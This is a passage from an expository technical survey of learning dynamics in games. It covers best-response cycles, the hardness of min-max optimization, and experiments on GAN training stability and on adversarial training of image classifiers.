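Each player best-responds to the other's whole history, so a new move has to overtake the old favourite before the other player reacts. If each stretch lasts r times as long as the one before, the condition for overtaking is r³ = r² + 1, so r ≈ 1.47. Each loop of six stretches then takes almost ten times as long as the previous loop.

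In the two-feature checking game, each stretch is longer than the last by a roughly fixed number of steps, so each becomes a smaller part of the history and the frequencies settle. Here each stretch remains the same fraction of the history, so the share of all checks that go to A keeps swinging between about 13 and 59 per cent instead of settling at a third. The protection from drawing an old check at random therefore does not improve with time.

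The players have little reason to want the cycle to end. One player or the other earns 1 at every step, so each player's average payoff stays between about 0.41 and 0.59, compared with a third at equilibrium.

*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) studies cycles of play that stay the same when the starting point changes slightly, including one through six pairs of moves. The definition requires the order of the moves to repeat but not the time spent on each, so a cycle can qualify even if its stretches keep getting longer, as they do in Shapley's game.

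Dropping the zero-sum assumption does not make cycling more likely in general. In a random zero-sum game with ten moves per player, the chance that a pure equilibrium exists is (10!)²/19!, about 1 in 9,000. If the two players' payoffs are independent, the chance in large games is about 63 per cent. Alternating best responses cannot settle without a pure equilibrium, and they may cycle even when one exists. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) analyses the number and length of these cycles for several kinds of random game, including zero-sum games.

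### What low regret allows

Outside two-player zero-sum games, no-regret learning has a much weaker guarantee than convergence to a Nash equilibrium. As the players' regret vanishes, the frequencies of the pairs of moves they have played approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are distributions over pairs of moves in which neither player would gain by switching to one fixed move for every draw. In these games, the players' separate frequencies in such a distribution need not form a Nash equilibrium.

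The players can even spend all their time on moves that are always worse than an alternative, a result for which Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite Viossat and Zapechelnyuk. For example, suppose a teacher tests topic A or B while a student revises one of them, and each earns 1 if the topics match and 0 otherwise. Each can also make an improvement, such as looking for mistakes, that adds 0.1 to their own score whatever the other does. If they alternate together between A and B and never make the improvement, every move they make is worse than the same move with the improvement.

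Each player earns 1 in every round. The best fixed move, staying on one topic and always making the improvement, would earn 1.1 in half the rounds and 0.1 in the other half, or 0.6 on average. Both players therefore have negative regret, although each could have earned 0.1 more in every round.

The no-regret guarantee allows the behavior in this example, but a typical learner would not show it. Under multiplicative weights, the improved move's score gains 0.1 on the inferior move's each round, so the probability of playing the inferior move shrinks exponentially. A stricter test, internal regret, also rules out the problem. It measures how much a player would have gained by replacing one move with another every time the first was played. Here, replacing "A" with "A plus the improvement" gains 0.1 each time. *Multi-agent online learning in time-varying games* (2018) explains that if internal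 regret vanishes, play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, which give no weight to dominated moves. So a designer should ask whether one check would have done better overall, and also whether, for each check, another would have done better on the occasions when that check was used.

### Games hidden inside networks

Training changes a neural network's strategy indirectly, by adjusting parameters that determine the strategy in a complicated way. The payoff can then be simple as a function of the strategies but neither convex nor concave as a function of the parameters. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) calls games of this kind hidden bilinear games.

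For a minimal version, give each player in the checking game one parameter, with y = tanh θ for the designer and x = tanh φ for the optimizer. Continuous gradient steps on the parameters give

dθ/dt = x(1 − y²) and dφ/dt = −y(1 − x²).

The extra factors slow each player down near a pure strategy, but the quantity

1/(1 − x²) + 1/(1 − y²)

stays constant, because its two terms change at rates −2xy and +2xy. The players therefore still follow closed loops. The 2019 paper proves that cycles and recurrence carry over to broader classes of hidden games, and that with discrete steps the players can diverge even for common functions such as sigmoids.

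Networks can also stop at points that are not equilibria. Suppose that, from its starting point, the designer's network can reduce its lean towards A only to 0.2. A small parameter change in either direction from there raises the lean again, and a lower lean requires very different parameters. The optimizer moves towards gaming only B, the designer moves to 0.2, and both slopes fall to zero. The designer earns −0.2, although always checking B would earn +1 against this optimizer. The 2019 paper calls such points spurious equilibria and gives conditions that rule them out.

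A contest can also be drawn into a loop that contains no stationary point. Consider

f(x, y) = xy − ε(x²/2 − x⁴/4) + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4),

where x and y are now unrestricted parameters. Gradient steps give

dx/dt = −y + ε(x − x³) and dy/dt = x + ε(y − y³).

For ε = 0.1, both slopes are zero only at (0, 0). The terms in ε push the players away from this point when they are close and pull them back when they are far away, so paths that start inside or outside a circle of radius about 1.15 end up near it. On plain xy, the size of the loop depends on where the players start.

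Looking ahead does not necessarily help. With h = 0.1, extragradient still moves away from (0, 0) because its inward pull is weaker than the outward push. Averaging the parameters is worse, because the average around the loop is (0, 0), where either player would gain by moving to +1 or −1. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher proved in 2021 that a wide range of min-max algorithms can converge, with probability as close to 1 as desired, to sets that contain no stationary point.

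### Finding a stationary point is hard

A cleverer rule might avoid these traps. Complexity theorists have asked whether any algorithm can reliably find an approximate stationary point, where neither player can improve at a rate above ε by making a small change. This is a modest target because a stationary point may still be a poor choice for both players.

The task is fairly easy with a single player. Each gradient step lowers a smooth function by an amount proportional to ε² until the slope is small enough, and a bounded function can't fall forever, so about 1/ε² steps are enough. With two players, one player's progress can undo the other's, and no quantity has to improve at every step.

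Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in 2021 that an approximate stationary point always exists but can be very hard to find. Their hardness proof needed joint constraints, under which one player's move limits the other's moves. A designer and an optimizer usually have separate budgets, so the result did not clearly apply to them.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) removed that restriction in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proving that the problem is PPAD-hard even if each player's options don't depend on the other's choices. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, including finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary two-player game. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for the hardest problems in the class.

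Earlier hardness proofs for Nash equilibria made one player copy the other. That fails in a zero-sum game, because if one player gains by moving closer to the other, the other gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead combined two hard problems. At every stationary point of their construction, either a simulated circuit works correctly, which solves one problem, or part of it fails in a way that reveals a solution to the other.

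Later papers closed most of the remaining escape routes:

- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, proved that an algorithm that can only ask for values and slopes of the function needs a number of queries exponential in the number of parameters, even for moderate precision. This holds whether or not PPAD problems turn out to be easy, and however much the algorithm computes between queries.
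- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, showed that PPAD-hardness holds for quadratic functions in which each variable appears in at most three terms. It also holds for zero-sum games between two teams of two, where teammates share a payoff but choose separately.
- Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, found that high precision is hard to reach even if each player controls a single number. Any deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries, so a hundredfold gain in precision costs about ten times as many.

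The result on teams is the most relevant to measures, because several regulators who share a goal but set their rules separately play this kind of game against several firms. Two-player matrix games are easy to solve, but splitting each side into two players can make the problem hard.

These are all worst-case results. They rule out an update rule that works efficiently for every smooth payoff, even if one programmer controls both players. The functions in the proofs encode puzzles that no real training run would contain, so the results do not show that typical networks are hard to train against each other.

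### A limit that does not depend on computing power

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that in some games no rule leads players to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point if it is continuous and deterministic and chooses the next strategies from the current ones alone. An earlier version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), gives the proof for a game related to rock-paper-scissors, with three moves per player.

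The equilibria of that game form a closed ring inside the space of all strategies, which has no holes. If every path flowed into the ring and stayed there, the flow would continuously deform the whole space into the ring without tearing it, which is topologically impossible. Some paths must therefore end up elsewhere. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the same obstacle applies to approximate equilibria with errors up to about 0.09, and it also holds for a range of similar games.

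The game in the proof is not zero-sum. The equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game form a convex set, which cannot have a hole, so this obstacle never arises in the checking game. Suitable rules exist for most other games, but the ones that Milionis and colleagues construct move directly toward an equilibrium that has already been computed. The theorem also does not cover rules that use randomness or remember past play, and at least one randomized rule is known to reach approximate equilibria almost surely.

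## Experiments on generative adversarial networks

In a GAN, the measure is D(x), the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image x is real. The discriminator adjusts to raise

(average of log D(x) over real images) + (average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated images),

and the generator adjusts to lower the same sum. A discriminator that had fully adapted to the current generator would give

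D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x)),

where p_real and p_gen are the densities of x among real and generated images. If the two distributions match, this is one half everywhere. The true goal is therefore an equilibrium of the game, as long as the generator can reproduce the real distribution. Researchers also control both players and know the payoffs exactly, so GANs are a good place to look for the cycles that the theory predicts.

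### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the game to one number per player. All the real data sit at 0, and the generator puts all its output at t. The discriminator gives a point x the score sx, which it converts into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−sx)). Let p be the probability that it gives the generated point. Continuous gradient steps are then

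rate of change of t = ps and rate of change of s = −pt.

As on xy, the squared distance from the equilibrium, t² + s², stays constant, so the players circle it forever.

Suppose the generator starts to the right of the data. The discriminator learns a negative slope, which pushes the generator left. The slope steepens as long as t is positive, so it is steepest when the generator reaches the data. The generator overshoots, and the same thing happens on the other side.

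The Jacobian, the matrix describing how the two rates respond to small changes in t and s, gives the same answer. At the equilibrium p is ½, so the matrix has rows (0, ½) and (−½, 0) and eigenvalues ±½i. The real part of an eigenvalue is the rate at which small deviations grow or shrink, and the imaginary part is the speed of rotation. Here the real part is zero, so small deviations rotate around the equilibrium without growing or shrinking.

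In practice the generator usually raises log D(x) on its own images instead of lowering log(1 − D(x)), because this gives it stronger gradients early in training. The game is then no longer zero-sum. On the Dirac-GAN, the rate of change of t becomes (1 − p)s, and the players converge, but Mescheder and colleagues found that they do so extremely slowly. Near the equilibrium, the squared distance r² shrinks at an average rate of about r⁴/8, so getting from a distance of 0.1 to 0.01 takes roughly 6,300 turns around the equilibrium.

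### Gradient penalties

A more effective remedy is to penalize the discriminator for having a slope at all. Subtracting (g/2)s² from its payoff changes its rule to

rate of change of s = −pt − gs,

and the eigenvalues become −g/2 ± √(g²/4 − ¼). Both real parts are negative for any g above zero, so training converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium and takes small enough steps.

| Penalty g | Eigenvalues | Motion near the equilibrium |
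|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | Circles forever |
| 0.1 | −0.05 ± 0.5i | Spirals in, nearly halving the distance each turn |
| 1 | −0.5 (twice) | Moves in without circling |
| 10 | −0.025 and −9.97 | Moves in without circling, but very slowly |

Too strong a penalty slows training because it keeps the slope too small to move the generator.

This is a regularizer that only the designer applies. It does not shift the equilibrium, because its reference point, a slope of zero, is already the equilibrium slope. WGAN-GP, a popular alternative, lacks this property because its penalty pulls the size of the slope towards 1. It is a version of the Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator gives unbounded scores with a limited slope instead of probabilities. Mescheder and colleagues show that WGAN-GP does not converge in the Dirac-GAN.

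Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) argue that image GANs have the same problem as their toy example. Photographs fill only a thin sheet in the space of all possible pixel values. No real images lie off the sheet, so nothing pulls the discriminator's slope in those directions to zero, even when the generator is perfect. For general GANs, they propose two penalties based on the squared slope of the discriminator's score with respect to the image. R1 applies at real images and R2 at generated ones. They prove that, with either penalty, training converges from any starting point near a suitable equilibrium at which the generator reproduces the data.

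In the image experiments, the generator trained without a penalty soon produced only a few kinds of image. With the R1 penalty, training was stable on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on faces of 1024 × 1024 pixels.

### Generators that hop between modes

An earlier experiment in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) shows cycling most clearly. The data were points in the plane, grouped in eight tight clusters (modes) evenly spaced around a circle. An ordinary GAN put nearly all its output on one cluster at a time and kept rotating through them.

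This is the checking game with eight features. The generator's best response to a fixed discriminator is to put all its output on the point with the highest score. The discriminator then lowers that point's score, and another cluster becomes the best target.

Metz and colleagues stopped the hopping by "unrolling" the discriminator. Before each generator step, the program simulates several discriminator steps and computes how they would change in response to the generator. The generator's gradient then includes a term for this response, which a Stackelberg leader considers and a simultaneous learner ignores. Here the leader is the optimizer, not the measure designer. With ten simulated steps, the generator's samples quickly spread over all eight clusters. The computation per training step grows in proportion to the number of simulated steps.

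Unrolling helped less, but still clearly, on a harder task in which each image combined three handwritten digits, for 1,000 possible combinations. With a small discriminator, unrolling raised the number of combinations that the generator produced from about 31 to 327. With a discriminator twice that size, the number rose from 628 to 817. Larger GANs covered all 1,000 without unrolling, so plain training doesn't always lead to hopping.

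Metz and colleagues also tried training the generator against several past discriminators at once, which resembles drawing old measures from an archive. Using the most recent few made no visible difference. Using five that were further apart in time made training less stable, and longer gaps made it less stable still. They suspect that a discriminator is accurate only in regions where it has recently trained, so the generator can exploit an old one's errors elsewhere. This does not contradict the theorem on time averages, which covers the whole history of play between low-regret players. However, it shows that adding a few old measures can be worse than adding none when the optimizer can produce outputs that those measures were never used to evaluate.

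### Rotation in image GANs

In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) looked for rotation in larger networks. They trained GANs with the usual loss and with WGAN-GP on a mixture of two normal distributions, on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They then estimated the largest eigenvalues of the Jacobian at the best-performing parameters. Almost all the models had eigenvalues with large imaginary parts, as the Dirac-GAN does, but most also showed attraction towards the stopping point. They separately checked the direction of the players' gradients and again found a mixture of rotation and attraction.

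These measurements describe what would happen after a small push away from one point. They don't show that the training run completed a full loop.

The stopping points were mostly stable, but they were not Nash equilibria. In every case, the generator could have lowered its own loss immediately if the discriminator had stayed still. An example from Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar (2019), in *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs*, shows how such a point can be stable. One player chooses x to minimize, and the other chooses y to maximize,

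x² + 10xy + y².

The point (0, 0) is the worst possible choice of y when x is 0, since any other y gives a larger value. With step sizes of 0.09 for x and 0.01 for y, however, a simultaneous step gives

x′ = 0.82x − 0.9y and y′ = 0.1x + 1.02y,

and the players spiral into (0, 0), getting about 4 per cent closer per step on average. If y rises above zero, x falls in response, and the term 10xy then pushes y back down. With equal step sizes they spiral outward instead. Stability here depends on how quickly each player responds, which the definition of a Nash equilibrium leaves out.

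### GANs without an equilibrium

Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, tested whether trained GANs had reached a Nash equilibrium, where the generator cannot improve its objective against a fixed discriminator. They trained three standard types of GAN on MNIST and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, for 200,000 generator steps each. Then they held the discriminator fixed and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. In all six experiments, the objective improved rapidly while the images lost all their quality. The discriminator had guided the generator well while both were training, but it stopped being a useful measure of image quality once it was fixed.

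Better training might not help, because some GAN games have no Nash equilibrium. Suppose the real data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, while the generator can shift its output but can't spread it beyond a standard deviation of 1. Its closest match has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a Wasserstein GAN, the best discriminator against this output gives points higher scores the farther they are from 0, because the real data are more spread out. But if that discriminator stays fixed, the generator can raise its score without limit by shifting all its output farther to one side.

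Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that no Nash equilibrium exists in this game or in similar games with several other standard losses. Common techniques for stabilizing GANs limit the generator in a comparable way. But some limits still allow an equilibrium, as in the Wasserstein game when the real data are narrower than anything the generator can produce. The theorem covers only pure strategies, in which one generator plays one discriminator, and not mixtures of several.

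The proximal equilibrium is a weaker standard than the Nash equilibrium. It lets the discriminator make a limited response before the generator's move is evaluated. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) explains that proximal equilibria range from a Nash equilibrium, where the discriminator does not respond, to a Stackelberg equilibrium, where it responds fully.

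Schäfer and colleagues reject the idea that GANs work because training approaches the equilibrium of a well-chosen game. A discriminator with no limit on its slope can memorize the training images and reject everything else, so once it has fully adapted to a generator, its score is the same whether the generator is good or bad. Limiting the slope avoids this but requires a way to measure the distance between images, and the usual pixel-by-pixel distance matches human perception poorly.

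"Implicit competitive regularization in GANs" (Schäfer et al., 2020) proposes that GANs succeed because of how the generator and discriminator interact during training. On this account, a good generator lasts because its remaining flaws are hard to learn, and it keeps changing before the discriminator can exploit them. One experiment started from a GAN that was already producing good MNIST digits. When only the discriminator continued training, its loss soon fell almost to zero. When both players continued, the losses stayed fairly stable for the same number of steps, although they would eventually have diverged. On CIFAR-10, the paper's best image scores came from a WGAN-GP with the gradient penalty removed, trained with an update in which each player anticipates the other's response.

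The digit experiment supports part of this account, since the discriminator moved away from the good solution more slowly in joint training than when it trained alone. It doesn't show why the points that joint training stabilizes should have good generators. Schäfer and colleagues explain this with a plausible hypothesis that the discriminator learns visible flaws faster than invisible ones.

### Averaging parameters and looking ahead

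If a generator is circling a good solution, the average of its parameters might lie closer to that solution than its current ones. The theorem on average strategies does not cover this, but Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues (2018), in *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training*, found that it often works. They kept the average outside the training loop, so it never affected the game. A uniform average gives equal weight to every step after a chosen start. An exponential average follows

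new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × current parameters,

with β usually at 0.9999, so old parameters gradually fade.

They scored the images by Fréchet inception distance (FID), where a lower score is better. FID compares the features that a trained image classifier extracts from real and generated images.

| Dataset | No averaging | Uniform average | Exponential average |
|---|---|---|---|
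| CIFAR-10 | 16.84 | 16.59 | 12.56 |
| STL-10 | 22.33 | 26.11 | 19.64 |
| ImageNet | 24.59 | 26.77 | 21.83 |

The uniform average, which the theory of zero-sum games favours, made two of the three results worse. Yazıcı and colleagues think that the generator moves between regions of parameter space during training, and that averaging parameters from different regions works poorly.

On xy, an exponential average keeps circling, but in a much smaller circle. If each step rotates the players by 0.01 radians and β is 0.9999, the average circles at about a hundredth of the original radius. The averaging has to cover many full cycles for this to work, so it does little against a cycle that takes most of the training run.

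On a grid of 16 clusters, Yazıcı and colleagues saw the generator drop some clusters and later recover them while dropping others. The averaged generator covered the clusters much more evenly. Averaging also improved GANs that already used optimistic steps or a zero-centred gradient penalty. They take this as a sign that those methods still cycle. But averaging also smooths out the noise from training on small random batches, and it helps in ordinary training with no opponent, so the improvement may have other explanations.

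Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, added extragradient's look-ahead step to Adam, a standard optimizer for neural networks. They trained a WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10 five times with each method. Their main measure was the inception score, which is high when a trained classifier assigns each generated image to one class with high probability and the images together cover many classes.

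| Method | Score without averaging | Score with uniform averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, simultaneous steps | 7.51 | 7.68 |
| Adam, five discriminator steps per generator step | 7.57 | 8.01 |
| Optimistic Adam | 7.98 | 8.18 |
| Adam with extragradient | 7.90 | 8.47 |

Looking ahead helped, as the theory suggests, raising the score by about 0.4. But ordinary Adam worked tolerably well without it, whereas on xy, training converges with it and diverges without it. Rotation is probably one of several things that limit a GAN of this kind.

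### GAN practice since 2025

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, built a simpler model, R3GAN, around two changes to the loss. The discriminator compares each generated image with a real one instead of scoring them separately, and both the R1 and R2 penalties apply. They tested the changes on the task with 1,000 combinations of digits:

| Loss | R1 only | R1 and R2 |
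|---|---|---|
| Images scored separately | Diverges | 693 combinations |
| Images scored in pairs | Diverges | 1,000 combinations |

Huang and colleagues prove that training with the paired loss and R1 alone converges near an equilibrium, yet in practice it diverged early at every penalty strength they tried, from 0.1 to 100. The theorem doesn't cover the start of training, when the generator is far from the data. R1 penalizes the discriminator's slope only at real images, so at that stage it barely restrained the slope at generated ones, and that slope exploded. The table also shows that divergence and missing combinations are separate problems, though people often treat them as one. Adding the R2 penalty stopped the divergence, but only the paired loss then recovered all the combinations.

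With the stable loss, Huang and colleagues could drop many of the tricks in StyleGAN2, a leading GAN from 2019, and use a more modern network. On faces of 256 × 256 pixels, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, it reached 2.09 with a single pass through the network. EDM, a diffusion model that generates images by removing noise over many steps, needed 79 passes to reach 2.23. Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on large ImageNet images or on text-to-image generation. Later in the year, *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) used R3GAN to generate images of embryos.

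Discriminators also help make diffusion models faster. In adversarial distillation, a second model learns to do in one or a few steps what the diffusion model does in many, and training against a discriminator makes the second model's outputs look more realistic. Stability AI's image generator SDXL Turbo (2023) used this method with an R1 penalty. ByteDance's video generator Seaweed-APT (2025) used an approximation to R1 that penalizes the discriminator if its score changes when a little noise is added to a real video. Both started from a trained diffusion model, so the generator's outputs were already close to the data, which may be why a penalty at real data was enough.

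### What image scores can show

A good image score does not show that training has converged. Yazıcı and colleagues scored their models every 10,000 steps and reported the best result, and Gidel and colleagues also reported best scores. A generator that keeps cycling can get a high best score if it passes through one good point. Berard and colleagues also found a model at an unstable point that performed about as well as models at stable ones.

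Scores can also fail to show that modes are missing. On CIFAR-10, Metz and colleagues saw no obvious difference in visual quality between GANs with and without unrolling. For each training photograph, they then searched for the closest image that each GAN could produce. Among four versions, the one with ten unrolling steps came closest for 61 per cent of the photographs, and the one without unrolling for less than 1 per cent.

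A change can improve one score and worsen another. In Yazıcı and colleagues' experiments on STL-10, uniform averaging improved the inception score from 7.96 to 8.23 but worsened FID from 22.33 to 26.11.

FID is itself subject to Goodhart's law, because it relies on a classifier trained on ImageNet and some GANs use another ImageNet classifier inside their discriminator. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that this improves FID without making the images look better to people. One such model, StyleGAN-XL, had a slightly better FID than R3GAN on CIFAR-10 (1.85 against 1.96) but a worse diversity score (0.47 against 0.57).

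Mescheder and colleagues noted that no available metric could reliably detect non-convergence in high dimensions, so they measured non-convergence on two-dimensional data. Farnia and Ozdaglar's freezing test works on images. It estimates how much the generator could gain from further training while the discriminator is frozen, which is one of the two terms in the duality gap. A large gain rules out a Nash equilibrium, but a small one could mean that the optimizer failed to find a larger gain.

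## Experiments on adversarially trained classifiers

An image classifier can mislabel a photograph after a change too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training tries to prevent this by training the classifier on images that an attacker has altered. The classifier corresponds to the measure designer in a metric arms race. The attacker is usually a search procedure that starts afresh on every image, unlike a GAN's generator, which is a network that learns over time.

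### Attack, refit, repeat

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the problem as

min over θ of the average of (max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)),

where θ stands for the classifier's parameters, x is an image, y its correct label, δ the alteration and L the loss. The alteration has to stay within a budget ε. For colour photographs, ε is often 8/255, so each colour value can change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

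The attacker approximates the inner maximum by projected gradient descent (PGD), taking several small steps that raise the loss and returning to the nearest allowed image whenever a step exceeds the budget. The classifier then adjusts its parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, and the attacker starts again. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a network that correctly labelled 87.3 per cent of unaltered test images (its standard accuracy) and 45.8 per cent of images altered by a 20-step attack (its robust accuracy).

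If each player finished optimizing before the other moved, this would be alternating best response, which loops forever in the checking game. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that alternating best response can also fail to converge in adversarial training, even with a linear classifier.

### A weight that keeps changing sign

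In their game, the label y is +1 or −1, and each example has d features that are independent of each other once the label is known. Feature i has mean yμ_i. The classifier gives it a weight w_i, adds up the weighted features and predicts the sign of the total. Its loss is

max(0, 1 − y(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d)) + (λ/2)(w₁² + … + w_d²),

where the last part penalizes large weights. The attacker can move each feature by up to ε, and its best response is to move every feature by the full ε against the classifier's weight.

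A feature is non-robust if |μ_i| ≤ ε, since the attacker can then move its mean to zero or beyond. Balcan and colleagues prove that if a non-robust feature has a positive weight in one round, its weight in the next round is zero or negative, and that a negative weight is likewise followed by a zero or positive one.

Suppose the weight is positive. The attacker subtracts yε, so the feature's mean becomes y(μ_i − ε), which is zero or has the wrong sign. On average, the feature then doesn't move the classifier's total toward the correct label. Because the loss is convex and the features are independent, setting the weight to zero would not raise the average loss and would reduce the penalty. The best weight therefore can't be positive.

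Take one feature with mean 0.01 and a budget of 0.02, and consider examples with y = +1. As long as the classifier's total stays below 1, its average loss is 1 − w × (mean) + (λ/2)w², so the best weight is the mean divided by λ. With λ = 0.01, the players go through this loop:

| | Attacker's shift | Mean after the shift | Classifier's new weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight was positive | −0.02 | −0.01 | −1 |
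| Weight was negative | +0.02 | 0.03 | 3 |
| Equilibrium | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |

If the classifier sets the feature's weight to exactly zero and the attacker then stops perturbing the feature, the feature's mean returns to 0.01 and the classifier starts using it again, so the loop continues.

Balcan and colleagues prove that training the whole classifier does not converge if there are enough non-robust features, λ is large enough and the budget is more than twice each non-robust feature's mean. Under these conditions, non-robust features have a substantial share of the weight in every round, and none of their weights can keep its sign.

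### The robust equilibrium

The game does have an equilibrium. In the one Balcan and colleagues construct, the attacker moves robust features by the full budget but moves each non-robust feature only until its mean is zero. The non-robust features are then uninformative on average, so the classifier gives them no weight. The attacker therefore gains nothing by moving those features differently.

The classifier is the same in every equilibrium, although the attacker's alterations may differ. In a zero-sum game, pairing one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another doesn't change the payoff. Here, because of the penalty on weights, only one classifier is best against any given alteration, so two equilibria can't have different classifiers.

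Neither player randomizes at this equilibrium. But a shift of −0.01 lies between the two extremes, much as a coin toss lies between two pure checks, so a player who always chooses an extreme will miss it.

Averaging the two shifts equally doesn't produce the equilibrium either. The shifts of −0.02 and +0.02 cancel, which leaves the feature's mean at 0.01. The classifier's best response is then a weight of 1, which the attacker can exploit. The two shifts give means of −0.01 and 0.03, so the attacker would have to subtract three times as often as it adds to bring the mean to 0. Alternating best response uses each shift half the time, and the theorem on time averages doesn't apply to it because it is not a no-regret rule. The classifier's weights of −1 and 3 also average to 1, which is not the equilibrium weight.

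### Why smaller steps help

Suppose the classifier takes only one gradient step of size h before the attacker responds. Near zero, the penalty has little effect, so the weight falls by about 0.01h when it is positive and rises by about 0.03h when it is negative. It therefore takes three steps down for every step up and stays within about 0.03h of zero. The attacker subtracts three quarters of the time, so its average shift is −0.01, as at equilibrium. With h = 0.01, the bound on the weight is about 0.0003, whereas the weight swings between −1 and 3 when the classifier refits completely.

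Here a designer who adjusts gradually faces an optimizer who responds fully and at once, and the designer's current strategies are good most of the time. Mądry and colleagues give a more general reason for training deep networks this way. By Danskin's theorem, for smooth functions, a small enough step against the gradient of the loss at the worst alteration also reduces the worst-case loss. After a large step, a different alteration may become the worst. Their networks don't exactly meet the theorem's assumptions, but the loss on altered training images fell steadily.

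In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) prove that small steps can also work for a two-layer network. In their model, each image has a few patches with strong robust features and many patches with weak non-robust ones. Ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust features. Adversarial training suppresses them and strengthens the robust ones, even though the attacker takes only one gradient step.

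### Experiments with linear classifiers

Balcan and colleagues compared alternating training with a method that builds the attacker's best response into the loss. For a linear classifier, this loss is

max(0, 1 − y(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d) + ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|)),

plus the same penalty. A unit of weight on the feature in the example adds 0.01 to the average total but costs 0.02, so the best weight is zero. Minimizing this loss makes the classifier a Stackelberg leader.

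Their synthetic data had one robust feature, which matched the label 70 per cent of the time, and 2,000 non-robust features like the one in the example. They trained each classifier for 50 rounds.

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 100% | 0% |
| Attacker's response built into the loss | 70% | 70% |

Each non-robust feature predicts the label only weakly, but together they predict it almost perfectly. Each has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the average of all 2,000 is about 45 of its own standard deviations from zero, so a classifier that weighted them equally would practically never be wrong on unaltered data. An attacker who moves each feature by 0.02 reverses the sign of the average and makes the classifier wrong practically every time. The other method gives up this accuracy and relies almost entirely on the robust feature.

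The weights kept fluctuating under alternating training but were more stable under the other method. These settings don't satisfy the sufficient condition in the non-convergence theorem, so the experiment suggests that non-convergence can also occur in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

The second test used handwritten 0s and 1s from MNIST with a budget of 64/255. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 20 per cent with alternating training and about 80 per cent with the response built in. The weights changed nearly three times as much per round under alternating training.

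The classifier took five gradient steps per round in these runs, but Balcan and colleagues also varied this number. With one step, the two methods had similar robust accuracy, as expected, because both losses have the same gradient at the classifier's current weights. Alternating training's accuracy was 10 percentage points lower with two steps than with one, and almost 20 points lower with three. More steps slightly improved the other method. Fitting each round's altered images more fully therefore made alternating training worse, even though it brought the classifier closer to its best response.

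The experiments cover only linear classifiers on one artificial dataset and one pair of digits. The attacker could compute its exact best response from a formula, but nobody knows such a formula for deep networks. It also lacked the memory of an attacker that is itself a learning model, such as a language model. Training a deep network usually takes one step per batch of freshly altered images, so it is closer to the one-step version, which worked well, than to the complete refits in the theorem.

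### Robust overfitting

Deep networks lose robustness during training, but usually not by cycling. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found what they called robust overfitting, in which the error on altered training images kept falling while the error on altered test images began to rise.

| Dataset | Budget | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
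|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The simplest remedy was to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and kept the version of the network that did best on them. With a smaller network, this gave a robust test error of 46.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.7 per cent for the best version at any point in that run. With early stopping, ordinary PGD training also matched TRADES, a newer method that had seemed clearly better.

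On CIFAR-10, the decline began shortly after a scheduled cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the classifier's steps. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) attribute this to a change in the balance between the classifier and the attacker. In their experiments, robust overfitting followed whenever they cut the rate, while robust test accuracy stayed level until the end of training if they didn't. They argue that smaller steps let the classifier memorize non-robust features of the altered training images, which gives attackers new ways to fool it on test images.

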